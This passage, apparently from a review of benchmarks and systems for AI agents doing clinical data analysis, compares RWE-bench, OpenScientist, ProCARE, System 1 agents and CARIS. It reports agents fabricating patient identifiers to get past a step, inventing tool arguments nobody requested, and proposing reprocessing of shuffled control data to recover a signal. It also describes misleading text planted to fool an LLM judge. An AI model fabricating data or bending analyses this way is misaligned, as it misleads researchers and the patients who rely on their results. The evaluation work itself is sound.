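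Bao and colleagues also chose the numerical limits for passing the checks. For example, an agent may refer patients with unfamiliar codes to a doctor, but it gets credit for this only if it still gives predictions for at least 80% of patients. One agent covered 83.2% and passed, but it would have received no credit with a limit of 85%. The limits don't affect the leakage counts, which depend only on whether a column is available.

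The provenance check also relies on the sources the agent declares. If the agent computes a column from length of stay but lists only age as its source, the column passes. When an agent writes its own code, LeakBench can compare the declared sources with the code that built the column. It still misses some forms of leakage in that code, such as scaling each patient's values with an average that includes the test patients.

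## Complete medical studies run by agents

The Moorfields experiment followed an agent through a single study. In 2026 two larger projects tested agents on many complete analyses. The projects gave their agents very different data and defined success differently, and their results seem to conflict. On RWE-bench, a set of 162 published hospital studies, the best agent succeeded on 39.9% of tasks. Experts reviewed a handful of case studies from OpenScientist, an agent that analyses data and searches the medical literature, and found the analyses largely correct.

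### Turning 162 articles into tests

Real-world evidence (RWE) means findings from routine records rather than from trials. To build the benchmark in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed and found 1,374 articles. They kept open-access observational studies that used version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV and reported at least one statistical result. For each study, they wrote a protocol consisting of a short background and the article's methods section with any results removed. The agent has to carry out this protocol in the programming language R, with access to the whole database.

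The agents in RWE-bench had many derived variables ready to use, because the researchers had already run the shared public code for MIMIC-IV. Some tasks also came with lists of diagnosis codes or predefined variables. RWE-bench therefore mainly tests how well agents select patients, combine tables and fit models, and provides less evidence about the derivations in M4Bench.

The questions come from the articles' abstracts. A language model replaced each numerical result with a blank and wrote a multiple-choice question about the main finding, and the researchers checked its work. In an example from their instructions, the finding is that patients with low albumin, a protein in the blood, were more likely to die. The agent must first choose whether low albumin went with a higher risk of death, a lower risk or no difference. Only if it chooses correctly does it see the next question, which asks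 for the odds ratios and their confidence intervals. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and 1 means no difference.)

This gate keeps the wording of the later question from revealing the direction. It also means that an agent that makes one wrong choice misses all the numerical questions that follow from it. The agent can submit each answer only once. The gate still leaks a little information, because an agent that sees the numerical question knows that its first answer was right and could favour an analysis that fits that answer.

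### When a result counts as reproduced

Li and colleagues allow the agent's numbers to differ from the article's. Two effect estimates agree if they are on the same side of 1 and their confidence intervals either both include 1 or both exclude it. Two p-values agree if both are below 0.05 or neither is.

In the albumin example, the published odds ratio for death in hospital was 1.51, with a confidence interval of 1.37 to 1.66. The table shows how the rule applies to three hypothetical results.

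| Agent's odds ratio | Same direction | Same significance | Agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 (0.98 to 2.30) | yes | no | no |
| 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) | no | yes | no |

The rule rejects 1.50, which is almost exactly the published estimate, and accepts 1.08, which makes low albumin look nearly harmless. An agent could get 1.50 by selecting too few patients and 1.08 by adjusting for the wrong variables. The rule suits a reader who only wants to know whether the article's conclusion holds up, but it doesn't test the analysis strictly.

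The standard for a whole task is much stricter, because the agent must answer every multiple-choice question correctly and every effect estimate and p-value must agree. If an agent got each answer right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would succeed on a task with nine answers only 39% of the time. On the 32 tasks with at least nine answers, the best agent succeeded 22.9% of the time.

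The agent with the 39.9% success rate still got parts of other studies right. On average, it answered 71.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and agreed with 60.3% of the effect estimates and 55.7% of the p-values. A score of 100% isn't a realistic target, since even Wang and colleagues' expert team matched the direction of the original estimate in only 82% of comparative studies. RWE-bench has no human score for comparison.

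### One model, three success rates

A language model needs other software, often called a scaffold, to run its commands, return the output and keep track of a long task. Li and colleagues tested three scaffolds and ran every task three times. The table shows the average success rates.

| Model | MLAB | OpenHands | RWEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.1% | 35.0% | 39.9% |
| o4-mini | | | 35.2% |
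| GPT-4.1 | 10.3% | 1.2% | 30.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | | | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | | | 6.2% |

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 30.9% of tasks with one scaffold and 1.2% with another. With OpenHands, it often submitted its first answer, asked whether to continue, and stopped because nobody was there to reply. With MLAB, it mostly ran out of steps. MLAB cut off the model's memory of earlier work, so the agent had to keep rechecking how to connect to the database. RWEAgent avoids this by summarising the history when it gets too long.

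These failures have little to do with medicine or statistics, and a researcher would notice them at once, but they make it risky to judge a model by its results with one scaffold. RWEAgent also had an advantage because Li and colleagues adapted it from an older agent after seeing that agent struggle in this setting.

### An automatic check of the cohorts

Agents can reach the published conclusion with the wrong patients, so Li and colleagues also checked the cohorts. Before submitting answers, each agent had to save a table of the patients it selected and the values needed to check them against the protocol's rules. Software rejected tables that were empty, had more than 50,000 patients or contained patient numbers that don't exist in MIMIC-IV. It then sampled up to 100 patients from each remaining cohort, and GPT-5 judged whether each one met the rules. A cohort failed if GPT-5 rejected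 more than 80% of the sample.

To test GPT-5 as a judge, two medical graduate students labelled 100 patients from each of ten cohorts as eligible or ineligible. Only 31 of the 1,000 were ineligible, so the researchers added 400 ineligible records by altering the values of real patients. They also inserted misleading text, such as "Meets all criteria", into a quarter of these records. On average, GPT-5 accepted 93.1% of the eligible patients and rejected 90.7% of the ineligible ones.

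The averages don't show some poor results. In the asthma cohort, GPT-5 rejected almost half of the eligible patients. The results from the three cohorts that contained real ineligible patients are more worrying. The table's last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Cohort | Altered records | Real ineligible patients | Ineligible records that GPT-5 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage | 40 | 7 | 40 |
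| Pancreatitis | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| Heart failure | 40 | 21 | about 42 |

We would expect these totals if GPT-5 caught every altered record and almost none of the real mistakes. Li and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately, so other combinations are possible. But an altered laboratory value is probably easier to spot than a patient who narrowly fails a vague rule, and a check that works only on planted errors would be of little use.

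The 80% limit is also very lenient. At GPT-5's average error rates, about 87% of a cohort's patients would have to be ineligible before the cohort failed. The check can't find eligible patients whom the agent left out. It also relies on the agent's own table, so it will miss any wrong value the agent put there.

### Which errors came from the cohort

The researchers reviewed the rejected cohorts by hand and found several causes, including ambiguity in the published methods. For example, a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, excluded patients with "malignant cancer", and the models disagreed about patients whose records had a code for past breast cancer. GPT-5 has to interpret the same phrase, so its verdict isn't necessarily better than the agent's.

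The small Qwen model produced 88 invalid cohorts, 27 of which included made-up patient numbers. Li and colleagues suggest that it invented patients because it couldn't do the task and needed a table to move on to the questions. Made-up patients are far worse than a crash, but a single database query can find them. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes failed the check for a harmless reason. It applied the rules properly but exported every patient it had considered, including those it had excluded.

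For most agents, the success rate fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points when successes with cohorts that failed the check were excluded, so few successes depended on a very wrong cohort. The check is much less useful for explaining failures. If an agent's cohort passed the check but its odds ratio was wrong, the agent may have fitted the wrong model, selected a moderately wrong group of patients or run into a mistake in the article.

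At Moorfields, the missing eyes were a cohort error. The error in the injection count was statistical, and it appeared even in runs with the correct set of eyes. Giving the agent a correct cohort on RWE-bench would separate the two kinds of error directly, by showing how many of its failures disappear.

### Newer models and messier databases

Current agents would probably do better than the success rates in RWE-bench suggest, since most of the models tested there date from 2025. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026 on a different kind of task. Each of the 126 tasks is a question about one MIMIC-IV patient, sometimes with a comparison group. The agent receives hospital records, notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds with their original times and identifiers. It has to work out, for example, which admission a heart tracing belongs to.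 The researchers favoured tasks that had already proved difficult.

The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, answered 54.0% of the questions correctly (68 answers), but only 29.4% of its runs (37) also passed every check on the work behind the answer. The other 31 correct answers came from work that failed at least one check, though some of these failures may concern only the format of the files. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, smaller models from the same period, never answered correctly and passed every check in more than 7.9% of runs. In the tests of these smaller models, the most common failure was linking evidence to the wrong patient or the wrong stay.

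MIMIC-IV is also tidier than the databases inside hospitals. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *VirtualTrialHarness* that the main part of the record system at the Mayo Clinic in the US alone has more than 150 tables and 2,000 documented fields. They built four artificial databases to imitate such systems, the largest with 1,024 tables, and wrote 24 study protocols. For each protocol, the agent had to produce the cohort, the eligibility decisions and the number of patients each rule removed. Every run included one clarification of the protocol and a chance to revise. The table shows how many revised runs got everything right.

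| Help for the agent | Simple database | Three complex databases |
|---|---|---|
| Names and structure of tables | 33 of 48 | 0 of 144 |
| Descriptions of the data as well | 13 of 48 | 0 of 144 |
| Search of local procedures | 45 of 48 | 87 of 144 |
| Local procedures selected for each step | 44 of 48 | 137 of 144 |

The local procedures are instructions on, for example, which table to trust and how to link a patient's records. Agents did badly without these instructions, as they did in M4Bench. Two older systems, which the researchers adapted for the test, could search the same procedures but still did poorly on the largest database. One of them, HealthFlow, ran without error in 41 of 48 attempts but got everything right in only one. In 23 of those attempts, it returned an empty cohort.

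The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the same team designed the databases, the procedures and the winning system. Clarifying the protocol didn't always help. With procedures selected for each step, the revised protocol corrected 19 runs but introduced errors into 11 that had been right.

### OpenScientist's prepared data

*Nature Medicine* published an article on the agent OpenScientist, with five case studies, in November 2026, according to Frontier's summary, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026). *OpenScientist*, a March preprint by Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), describes four of the case studies in detail. A scientist gives the agent a question and usually some data. Over ten rounds by default, the agent proposes hypotheses, writes and runs Python code and looks up articles, then writes a report. In the preprint, it ran on Claude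 Sonnet 4.5, and a run typically cost less than $10.

In all four cases, someone had done most of the data preparation before the agent started.

| Case | Data the agent received | Work left for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's blood tests | table of 325 people with brain scans, blood results and demographics, plus a data dictionary and the grant proposal | handle missing values, apply the analysis plan |
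| Survival | blood proteins, age, sex and time to death for 500 people | join the tables, choose and test a model |
| Brain cells | published gene activity for two groups of neurons | choose genes, compare cells |
| Multiple myeloma | gene activity in 99 samples labelled by stage of disease | compare stages, propose a mechanism |

The agent never had to find a diagnosis in billing codes, reconcile two hospitals' different names for the same test or decide when an admission began. These case studies are good evidence of how well the agent can analyse a research dataset, but they barely test whether it can build one from hospital records.

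### Ten runs on Alzheimer's blood tests

The Alzheimer's case was the closest to an ordinary clinical study. Its goal was to find which blood test best identifies people with amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The tests were judged against each person's brain scan. OpenScientist worked out the analysis from the grant proposal and ranked %pTau217, a measure of the protein tau, best. The study team had reached the same result in its own analysis with different software, and the accuracy figures were almost identical.

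That result comes from the last of ten runs. Roberts and colleagues found several errors in the earlier ones:

- The agent read empty cells as zeros, so people without a scan result counted as free of amyloid.
- It took the cut-off for a positive scan from the literature and ignored the study's own value of 18.41.
- It treated duplicate records in the uploaded file as separate people.
- It described its results as applying to the whole study, although the file covered only the people with confirmatory scans.
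- It sometimes left out sample sizes, confidence intervals or statistical methods.

The first error, which also appeared in the creatinine example, could make an accurate blood test look less accurate. If someone with amyloid has a positive blood test but no scan result, the agent records a negative scan and counts the correct blood result as a false positive.

The researchers fixed these problems by adding instructions and uploading a file without duplicates. They blame unclear prompts and the agent's assumptions while loading the data. That explanation is fair for the duplicates, which people had left in the file, but a competent analyst would normally check what an empty cell means. The team also had its own results to compare with the agent's, which a researcher asking a new question would not have.

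Reviewers checked every script in this case and found that the numbers in the report always matched the code's output. The same was almost always true at Moorfields. A match rules out invented results but not errors in the code, such as reading a blank as zero.

### What the experts found in the other cases

In the survival case, OpenScientist's model had a concordance of 0.796, compared with 0.615 for a model with only age and sex. A concordance of 0.615 is surprisingly low for people aged 18 to 99, since age usually predicts death well. The organisers may have chosen participants in a way that weakened the effect of age, but someone should check this before crediting the proteins with the whole gain.

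The preprint ranks the model third among published ones, but OpenScientist had tested it on half of the 500 people in its own dataset, not on the hidden data from the competition that supplied the dataset. The *Nature Medicine* version is stronger on this point because, Frontier reports, the model predicted survival in a hidden cohort. Keeping the test data hidden prevents an agent from adjusting its model to them.

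In the brain-cell case, an expert recalculated the differences in gene activity and got nearly the same values as the agent, but the agent's interpretation was weaker. The cells came from only eight donors, and the agent's main analysis treated cells from the same brain as independent, much like counting one patient's ICU stays as separate patients. The agent mentioned this limitation and checked whether the donors gave consistent results, but didn't use a model designed for such data. It also built one gene into its explanation because the difference in that gene's activity was statistically significant, although it was only about 1%.

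In the myeloma case, the agent tested its four hypotheses on 162 new samples and, as a control, on a copy of the same data with the disease stages shuffled at random. Roberts and colleagues report that three hypotheses held up in the real data but not in the shuffled data. Yet they write in their discussion that some hypotheses kept statistical support after shuffling. The agent noticed that the signal in the shuffled data was weak. Shuffling had left no biological signal to recover, but the agent suggested processing the data differently to recover it.

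The experts' reviews found problems that comparing final answers would not reveal, but not all the experts were independent of the work. Randall Bateman, first author of an earlier report on the Alzheimer's study, and Kejun Ying, first author of the paper on the survival competition, are authors of the preprint. The fifth case in *Nature Medicine* partly addresses this concern. In a blinded comparison that followed a plan fixed in advance, OpenScientist agreed with an independent human analysis of protein data.

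The cases also can't show how often OpenScientist succeeds. People ran it 93 times during development. After removing failed runs and those without a dataset, the researchers had 66 runs on 29 topics. They chose seven topics for the preprint, four of them as featured cases, mainly because the users were engaged and experts had finished their reviews. Engaged users probably wrote better prompts and corrected more mistakes.

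### Why both results can be right

RWE-bench and OpenScientist differ in almost every respect that affects the outcome.

| | RWE-bench | OpenScientist preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Data | whole hospital database with some derived variables | prepared research datasets |
| Cases | 162 studies that met fixed criteria | 4 featured topics out of 29 |
| Standard | agreement with a published article | expert judgment, sometimes with a human analysis |
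| Human help | none during the run | prompts and data revised between runs |
| Attempts | one submission per answer | ten runs in the Alzheimer's case |

An older experiment helps to separate the first and third rows. In *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility*, Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had agents repeat five published Alzheimer's studies from a curated dataset. The researchers picked 15 to 30 relevant columns for most studies and explained how to handle missing values, so the agents had even more help with the data than OpenScientist did. The agents reproduced an average of 53.2% of the findings per study, and they didn't use exactly the original statistical methods in any of them. The age of the model, GPT-4o, and the growth of the dataset since the original studies may have lowered the score. Even so, prepared data alone don't guarantee a high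 score when the standard is agreement with an article.

The same work can pass or fail depending on the standard used to judge it. An early OpenScientist run that counted missing scans as negative might still have ranked %pTau217 first and passed a test based on direction and significance, but an expert who read the code would have failed it. Conversely, an agent repeating the atrial fibrillation study might interpret "malignant cancer" sensibly, get a p-value of 0.06 instead of 0.04 and fail on RWE-bench, although an expert would accept its work.

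Reproduction is better for estimating how often an agent fails, because researchers can apply one rule to hundreds of studies. Expert review is better for judging whether a particular analysis is sound, but it is slow, and the result depends on the reviewers and the cases they see. A team that already has a clean table and a specialist to read the code is in much the same position as OpenScientist's users. For a team that plans to give an agent a protocol and a hospital database, the lower figures from RWE-bench and ClinLens are more relevant.

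Neither project measured how much time the agents save after people have corrected the work. Roberts and colleagues estimate from the scientists' own impressions that OpenScientist saves weeks or months per analysis. As Frontier points out, none of the five case studies compared what researchers find with and without the system.

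## Software that checks or restricts the agent

Expert review is slow, so several research teams have built software meant to stop silent errors before anyone reads the result. ProCARE lets an agent write code but checks the code and the report against a specification. System 1 agents write no text and can only choose from lists. CARIS runs the whole analysis without showing researchers the patient records.

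### From a study goal to a checked specification

*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) first profiles the data with ordinary code, recording each table's columns, value ranges, missing entries and possible links to other tables. The system then tries to match each column to a medical concept and checks that the units and values fit. It matched 83% of columns. The agent can still count or summarise an unmatched column, but it can't use it as an outcome or a treatment without recording an assumption.

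A language model turns the study goal into a structured specification that lists what each row represents, the tables and their links, the start of follow-up, the outcome, the statistical method and the kinds of claim the report may contain. If the specification names a column that isn't in the profile, the software rejects it before the agent writes any code.

After the agent runs its code, more checks look for rows that multiplied when tables were joined, events dated before follow-up began, and methods that differ from the specification. Each failure produces a record of the broken rule, the code responsible and the repairs allowed, and the agent uses this record to revise its work. The Moorfields experiment had no such checks, and its agent added an injection count that the plan excluded. ProCARE should catch that error because it compares the variables in the code with those in the specification.

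### One claim about recurrence-free survival

Fan and colleagues give a worked example about recurrence-free survival, the time patients live after liver cancer surgery without the cancer returning. In the specification, follow-up starts on the day of surgery, and the event date is the earlier of two recorded recurrence dates. A patient with neither date leaves the analysis at the last follow-up visit. Of the 1,295 patients, 1,215 had usable follow-up and 304 had a recurrence.

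If a recurrence date comes before the surgery, the software blocks the run until the agent excludes the record or reports the problem. Once the code passes, the system drafts a claim that the data can be used to summarize recurrence-free survival, but only for patients with valid surgery and follow-up dates.

The claim can enter the report only with an evidence certificate, which lists the results file, the figure, the function that built the table, the relevant parts of the specification and five date columns. The certificate also records the assumption that incomplete dates count as missing. The software checks that these links agree and that the wording isn't stronger than the specification allows. A claim that a treatment caused fewer recurrences would fail. A claim about particular side effects would also fail, because the tables meant to hold side effects contain no valid records.

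The claim passes, but its definition of recurrence-free survival is doubtful. That measure normally counts death as an event, while this specification counts only recurrences. Suppose researchers follow 100 patients for two years. The cancer returns in 20, and another 10 die without a recurrence, so recurrence-free survival is 70%. If the deaths only end those patients' follow-up, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is between 78% and 80%, depending on when they died. The specification does call the outcome a "proxy", but tracing the numbers would not reveal the problem, because each one would still match its source.

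The specification also links each patient to exactly one surgery, although the dataset has 1,325 surgery rows for 1,295 patients. ProCARE compares declared links with the profile, so it should have rejected this one. But the published specification may be a simplified illustration, and the later check for multiplied rows might catch the problem. The published profile counts only 165 men and 34 women, which suggests it describes a sample of about 200 rows. A profile made from a sample can miss rare codes and faults that occur only later in the file.

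### Results on liver-cancer and public data

The main test asked 12 research questions about the liver-cancer patients at three levels of detail each, making 36 tasks. The data came from one hospital's research forms, stored in 54 linked sheets, so they were more orderly than a raw hospital database. The table compares ProCARE, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, with that model alone, two versions of the model that received extra help, and two coding agents.

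| System | Code ran | Claims traced to evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with profile and output templates | 66% | 55% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with profile, templates and a file linking claims to evidence | 63% | 74% | 11% |
| Claude Code | 86% | 66% | 16% |
| Codex | 89% | 69% | 14% |
| ProCARE without certificates | 92% | | 26% |
| ProCARE | 92% | 90% | 6% |

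Several older or more specialised systems did much worse. The best of them, ReAct, produced working code 38% of the time.

ProCARE beat Codex at running code by about one task in 36. Its advantage in supporting claims is much larger and comes mainly from the certificates. Without them, ProCARE made unsupported claims more often than Codex did. Requiring Gemini to submit a file that linked its claims to evidence cut unsupported claims from 20% to 11%, so a research team could get part of this benefit with little effort.

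The profile mattered most for getting ProCARE's code to run. Only 18% of runs succeeded without it, compared with 69% without the repair step. Runs without the profile often failed because the agent invented columns or joined tables wrongly.

ProCARE's reports contained an average of 6.4 factual claims, so a 6% error rate means about one unsupported claim in every two or three reports. The remaining problems mostly involved causal wording, substitute outcomes and groups with too few events. When the request gave only a goal, 9% of claims were unsupported, compared with 3% when it named the variables and method.

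Fan and colleagues also ran 18 tasks on three public datasets, without changing the checks for each one. The code ran much less often.

| Dataset | Code ran: ProCARE | Code ran: Claude Code | Unsupported claims: ProCARE | Unsupported claims: Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays of diabetes patients | 64% | 60% | 7% | 12% |
| NHANES, a US health survey | 58% | 52% | 9% | 15% |
| TCGA liver-cancer records | 61% | 57% | 8% | 14% |

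None of these figures measures how often the results were right, because the benchmark has no reference implementation. Language models judged qualities that software couldn't check, such as whether an analysis suited its goal. Five experts, who didn't know which system had produced the work, gave average scores of 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. Their scores tended to rise and fall with the automatic ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But the scoring rules draw on ProCARE's profile, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this may still favour their system.

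If its checks work as designed, ProCARE can guarantee that an accepted analysis uses declared columns and that each certified number can be traced to the code that produced it. The specification may still address the wrong clinical question, as the missing deaths show.

### Agents that can only choose

*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) describes agents that cannot write text, which prevents some errors. "System 1" is a psychological term for fast, single-step judgments. The agents run on a hospital's own computer and use existing tools, such as a program that outlines organs on a scan. To call a tool, an agent has to supply the tool's name and values for its settings, known as arguments. When a language model writes these piece by piece, it can insert a value that nobody requested.

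A System 1 agent uses a decision model instead, which gives a probability for each option in a list. Suppose a researcher asks the agent to train a model on *cohort.csv* that predicts readmission, using five-fold testing. The agent works as follows:

1. It chooses one tool from the catalogue or "none of these".
2. It answers a yes-or-no question about whether the tool can do the task, and declines if the probability is below 50%.
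3. Ordinary code lists possible values for each argument. For the outcome column, these can include the names in the file's header.
4. The agent fills an optional argument only if the values in the request have a probability of at least 70%. Otherwise, the tool uses its default.
5. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the researcher for it with a fixed message.

The agent can't make up a file name, because every option comes from the request, the files named in it, the tool's description or a fixed rule. The same request always produces the same call on the same hardware and software.

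Tzanis and Klontzas compared six of these agents with nine language models that also ran locally. They tested each language model with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 18 versions. The catalogue had 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research. The main test had 1,952 requests, including 307 that no tool could handle. Another 174 requests left out a required value.

| Measure | Six System 1 agents | 18 language-model versions | Best System 1 agent | Most accurate language model |
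|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request fully correct | 81.4–93.9% | 61.4–91.3% | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Stated values filled correctly | 89.8–97.0% | 56.6–97.2% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Calls with an invented value | 0% | 5.5–19.7% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Missing required value invented | 0% | 0–62.1% | 0% | 27.6% |

The researchers compared every System 1 agent with every language-model version, making 108 pairs. The System 1 agent got significantly more requests fully correct in 73 pairs, and the language model did in 11. The best System 1 agent and the best language-model version were only 2.6 percentage points apart, so the stronger reason to use a System 1 agent is that it doesn't invent values. Most of the values the language models invented were for settings that weren't mentioned in the request. Some may have been sensible, but the person making the request hadn't chosen them.

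The zeros follow from the design, because the scoring accepts any value that was on the agent's list. The agents could still choose the wrong value from that list. When a required value was missing, each agent used something else from the request in its place in two to six of the 174 cases.

The test also put the language models at a disadvantage. They received no instructions beyond the request, and a simple rule against guessing might have helped. The researchers report that the language models behaved correctly on at most 5.7% of the 174 incomplete requests, but a model counted as correct only if it called the right tool and left the missing argument empty. A model that sensibly replied with a question would have failed.

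### What the restriction costs

A System 1 agent can only do what its tools do. If no tool calculates a SOFA score, the agent has to decline a request for one, whereas the agents in M4Bench could write the code themselves. It also can't supply medical knowledge that the request and tools lack, such as the diagnosis codes for kidney failure. The test didn't score such values, so it doesn't measure this weakness.

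The agents did worse with databases that rely on exact identifiers. For a clinical trials database, they filled in 82.9% of the stated values correctly on average, compared with 95.4% for language models with reasoning. The agents also declined only 57% of requests where a tool did the right task but on a different type of input, such as a tool that reads CT scans when the patient had an MRI. The language models declined even fewer.

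Tzanis and Klontzas scored the tool calls without running them. Even at 93.9% accuracy per call, all the calls in a ten-step analysis would be correct only about 53% of the time if errors were independent.

The design guarantees that the agent uses only permitted tools and that its values have a known source, but not that the tools calculate correctly. If a SOFA tool scores organs with missing data as healthy, the agent can call it correctly and still get a wrong score. These agents would therefore work best with functions that clinicians have already checked.

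### Research without seeing the records

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research*, built CARIS for researchers who can't program or aren't allowed to see patient records. The researcher describes a study in ordinary language. The agent explores the database's structure, writes rules for selecting the cohort, extracts a table and trains prediction models. It also drafts the ethics application and the final article. The researcher can revise the plan and documents but receives only outputs such as reports and charts.

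The team tested CARIS on three prediction tasks. Its best models had AUROCs of 0.715 for return to intensive care, 0.858 for kidney injury after surgery and 0.886 for progression from prediabetes to diabetes, similar to those in earlier research. A human evaluator found 82% of the items on a reporting checklist in the final articles, while a language model found 96%. Neither the checklist nor AUROC shows whether the agent extracted the right patients and values.

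For the diabetes task, Kim and colleagues' supplement defines diabetes as a fasting glucose of 100–125 mg/dL, an HbA1c of 5.7–6.4%, or a similar range on a third test. Those are the ranges for prediabetes; diabetes starts at a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or an HbA1c of 6.5%. This may be a slip in the text, but if the agent used the same ranges in its query, the model predicted the wrong outcome. Someone with access to the rows could check in minutes by looking at the test results of a few patients marked as diabetic in the table.

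CARIS also drops any column with more than half its values missing and fills the remaining gaps in numerical columns with the column's average. In the creatinine example, patient C had no test, so C would get 1.45 mg/dL, the average of A's and B's results. A researcher who sees only the charts couldn't tell that C's value was never measured.

The privacy protection has a gap too. CARIS hides the records from the researcher, but its agent can run database queries and tries out its cohort query on a limited sample. The language model used in the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran on an outside company's servers, so any patient rows in the query results could have reached that company. The tests used public research data and synthetic records, but a hospital would have to close this gap before using its own patients' records.

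### Does hiding the rows hide the faults?

Other systems also withhold the rows of data from the language model. In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) give the model only a summary of each column, with its type, range, number of missing values and a few example values. The model writes a program that runs where the data are stored, and it doesn't receive the results. *MedFeat* (2026) is stricter and gives its model column names, types and scores for how useful each column is, but no values.

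A column summary shows only some faults. The table includes examples from *RADAR* (2025), a test of how language models handle flawed tables.

| Fault | Column summary | Software with access to the rows |
|---|---|---|
| 9999 entered for a missing value | often visible as the maximum | can count the entries |
| Some results in a different unit | visible only if the values look extreme | can compare hospitals or years |
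| End time before start time | hidden, because each column looks normal | can count the rows |
| Blank means "not tested" at one hospital and "not sent" at another | hidden | hidden unless someone documented it |

Wrong units can be hard to find even with full access. In an experiment in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026), researchers divided some values by 100. A range check missed the change because the new values were still within the permitted range, but a check based on the median and spread detected it. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their system. It checks that a new file has the columns a saved program needs, but not whether the costs in those columns have changed from dollars to thousands of dollars.

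Hiding the rows conceals some faults, but hospitals can reduce the problem by running checks where the data is stored and releasing only the counts. Privacy rules may limit which counts they can release. DataSHIELD, a system for analysing records without moving them, withholds summaries based on too few data points, so a fault that affects two patients might never appear. *dsSynthetic* reports that analysts find it harder to write and correct code when they can't see the data.

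Withholding the rows from an agent does less harm when the data are already consistent. In *Capability and accuracy of usual statistical analyses in a real-world setting*, researchers used DataSHIELD on three databases with identical structures. The descriptive results matched those from the raw data except for some quartiles, but a model with several variables was somewhat less accurate. Access to the rows doesn't by itself prevent mistakes. OpenScientist had the full Alzheimer's table and still read empty cells as zeros.

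### Where automatic checks stop

If a researcher wants the highest creatinine from the first 24 hours in intensive care but writes only "the first 24 hours", the agent may count from the patient's arrival at the hospital instead.

ProCARE would record hospital arrival as the start time, confirm that the column contains valid dates and check that the code uses it, so the analysis would pass. In CARIS, the choice would appear in the cohort rules, where a careful reader might notice it. A System 1 agent would ask about the start time only if the tool's designer had made it a required argument. If the tool had a default, the agent would use it.

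This suggests that all these systems should require an explicit answer, with no default, for any choice on which competent researchers disagree. Such choices include when the time window starts, how to handle missing organ data and how to account for deaths.

Software can then enforce the answer, but it can't check whether the answer is clinically right. Other automatic checks have the same limit. LeakBench's provenance check relies on people to supply the times when information became available, and the automatic cohort check in RWE-bench relies on the wording of the eligibility rules. A clinician therefore has to approve the definitions before the agent starts.

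## Expert review and the rules for using the results

After a clinician approves the definitions, someone still has to check how the agent applied them. Whether that check works depends on what the reviewer sees, how long the review takes, and whether a fluent report makes the reviewer less careful.

### Planning before coding

A team led by researchers at the University of Illinois tested whether AI writes better analysis code when it starts from a plan, which a person can also review. The team published the results in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026 as *Making large language models reliable data science programming copilots for biomedical research*. Wang, Danek and colleagues described an earlier version of the work in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* (2024).

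The researchers turned analyses from 39 published studies into 293 coding tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R, using data from a public repository of cancer studies. For each task, the model received a question, a description of the tables and any code from earlier steps, and software tested its answer. For example, a model might have to count the patients and store the number under a given name, and the software would check that it equalled 20. The questions were precise and the tables fairly clean, so the tasks tested coding more than data preparation.

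In the earlier version, the models solved 35.3% of tasks without a plan and 56.6% with step-by-step instructions. The researchers wrote both the instructions and the reference solutions, so some of the gain may come from the instructions steering the models towards the expected method.

Letting the models correct their own code raised accuracy from 34.3% to 45.5%. The 45.5% figure is probably too optimistic for a new study, because the models saw test results before each correction, and a new study has no such tests. Even before correction, most wrong solutions ran without crashing. After correction, fewer solutions crashed, but more ran and gave a wrong answer, because the corrections had turned some crashes into silent errors.

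For the published version, the team built an agent that explores the data, writes a plan in ordinary language, revises the plan until it is complete, and then writes the code. The project's page, BioDSA's *DSWizard*, gives these first-attempt results for the Python tasks.

| Method | Easy (30 tasks) | Medium (38 tasks) | Hard (60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSWizard, the planning agent | 90% | 76% | 48% or 55% |
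| PlanPrompt | 63% | 58% | 48% |
| ManualPrompt, with expert hints | 63% | 37% | 13% |
| CoderAgent | 50% | 45% | 13% |

BioDSA gives two figures for DSWizard on the hard tasks. According to Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*, overall accuracy rose from below 40% to 74%. The 74% matches the simple average of 90%, 76% and 55%. Counting every task equally gives about 70%, because nearly half the tasks were hard, but that is still a large improvement.

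The contribution of human review is less clear. Live Science reports that a researcher reviewed the plan before the AI wrote any code, but BioDSA describes an agent that refines its own plan and doesn't mention a reviewer. The result is therefore good evidence for planning first but weak evidence that a human reviewer improves the plan.

A larger test by members of the same team also favours planning. In *BIODSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025), agents judged 1,029 hypotheses from published studies as true, false or impossible to check with the available data. In one experiment, GPT-4o either wrote code directly or followed a plan from another model, o3-mini. The researchers measured how often each method accepted false hypotheses and rejected true ones in seven types of study, and planning lowered 12 of the 14 error rates. In genomics studies, for example, the share of false hypotheses accepted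 fell from 7.7% to 5.4%, and the share of true ones rejected fell from 16.8% to 13.9%. Some of this gain may come from adding a second model rather than from planning.

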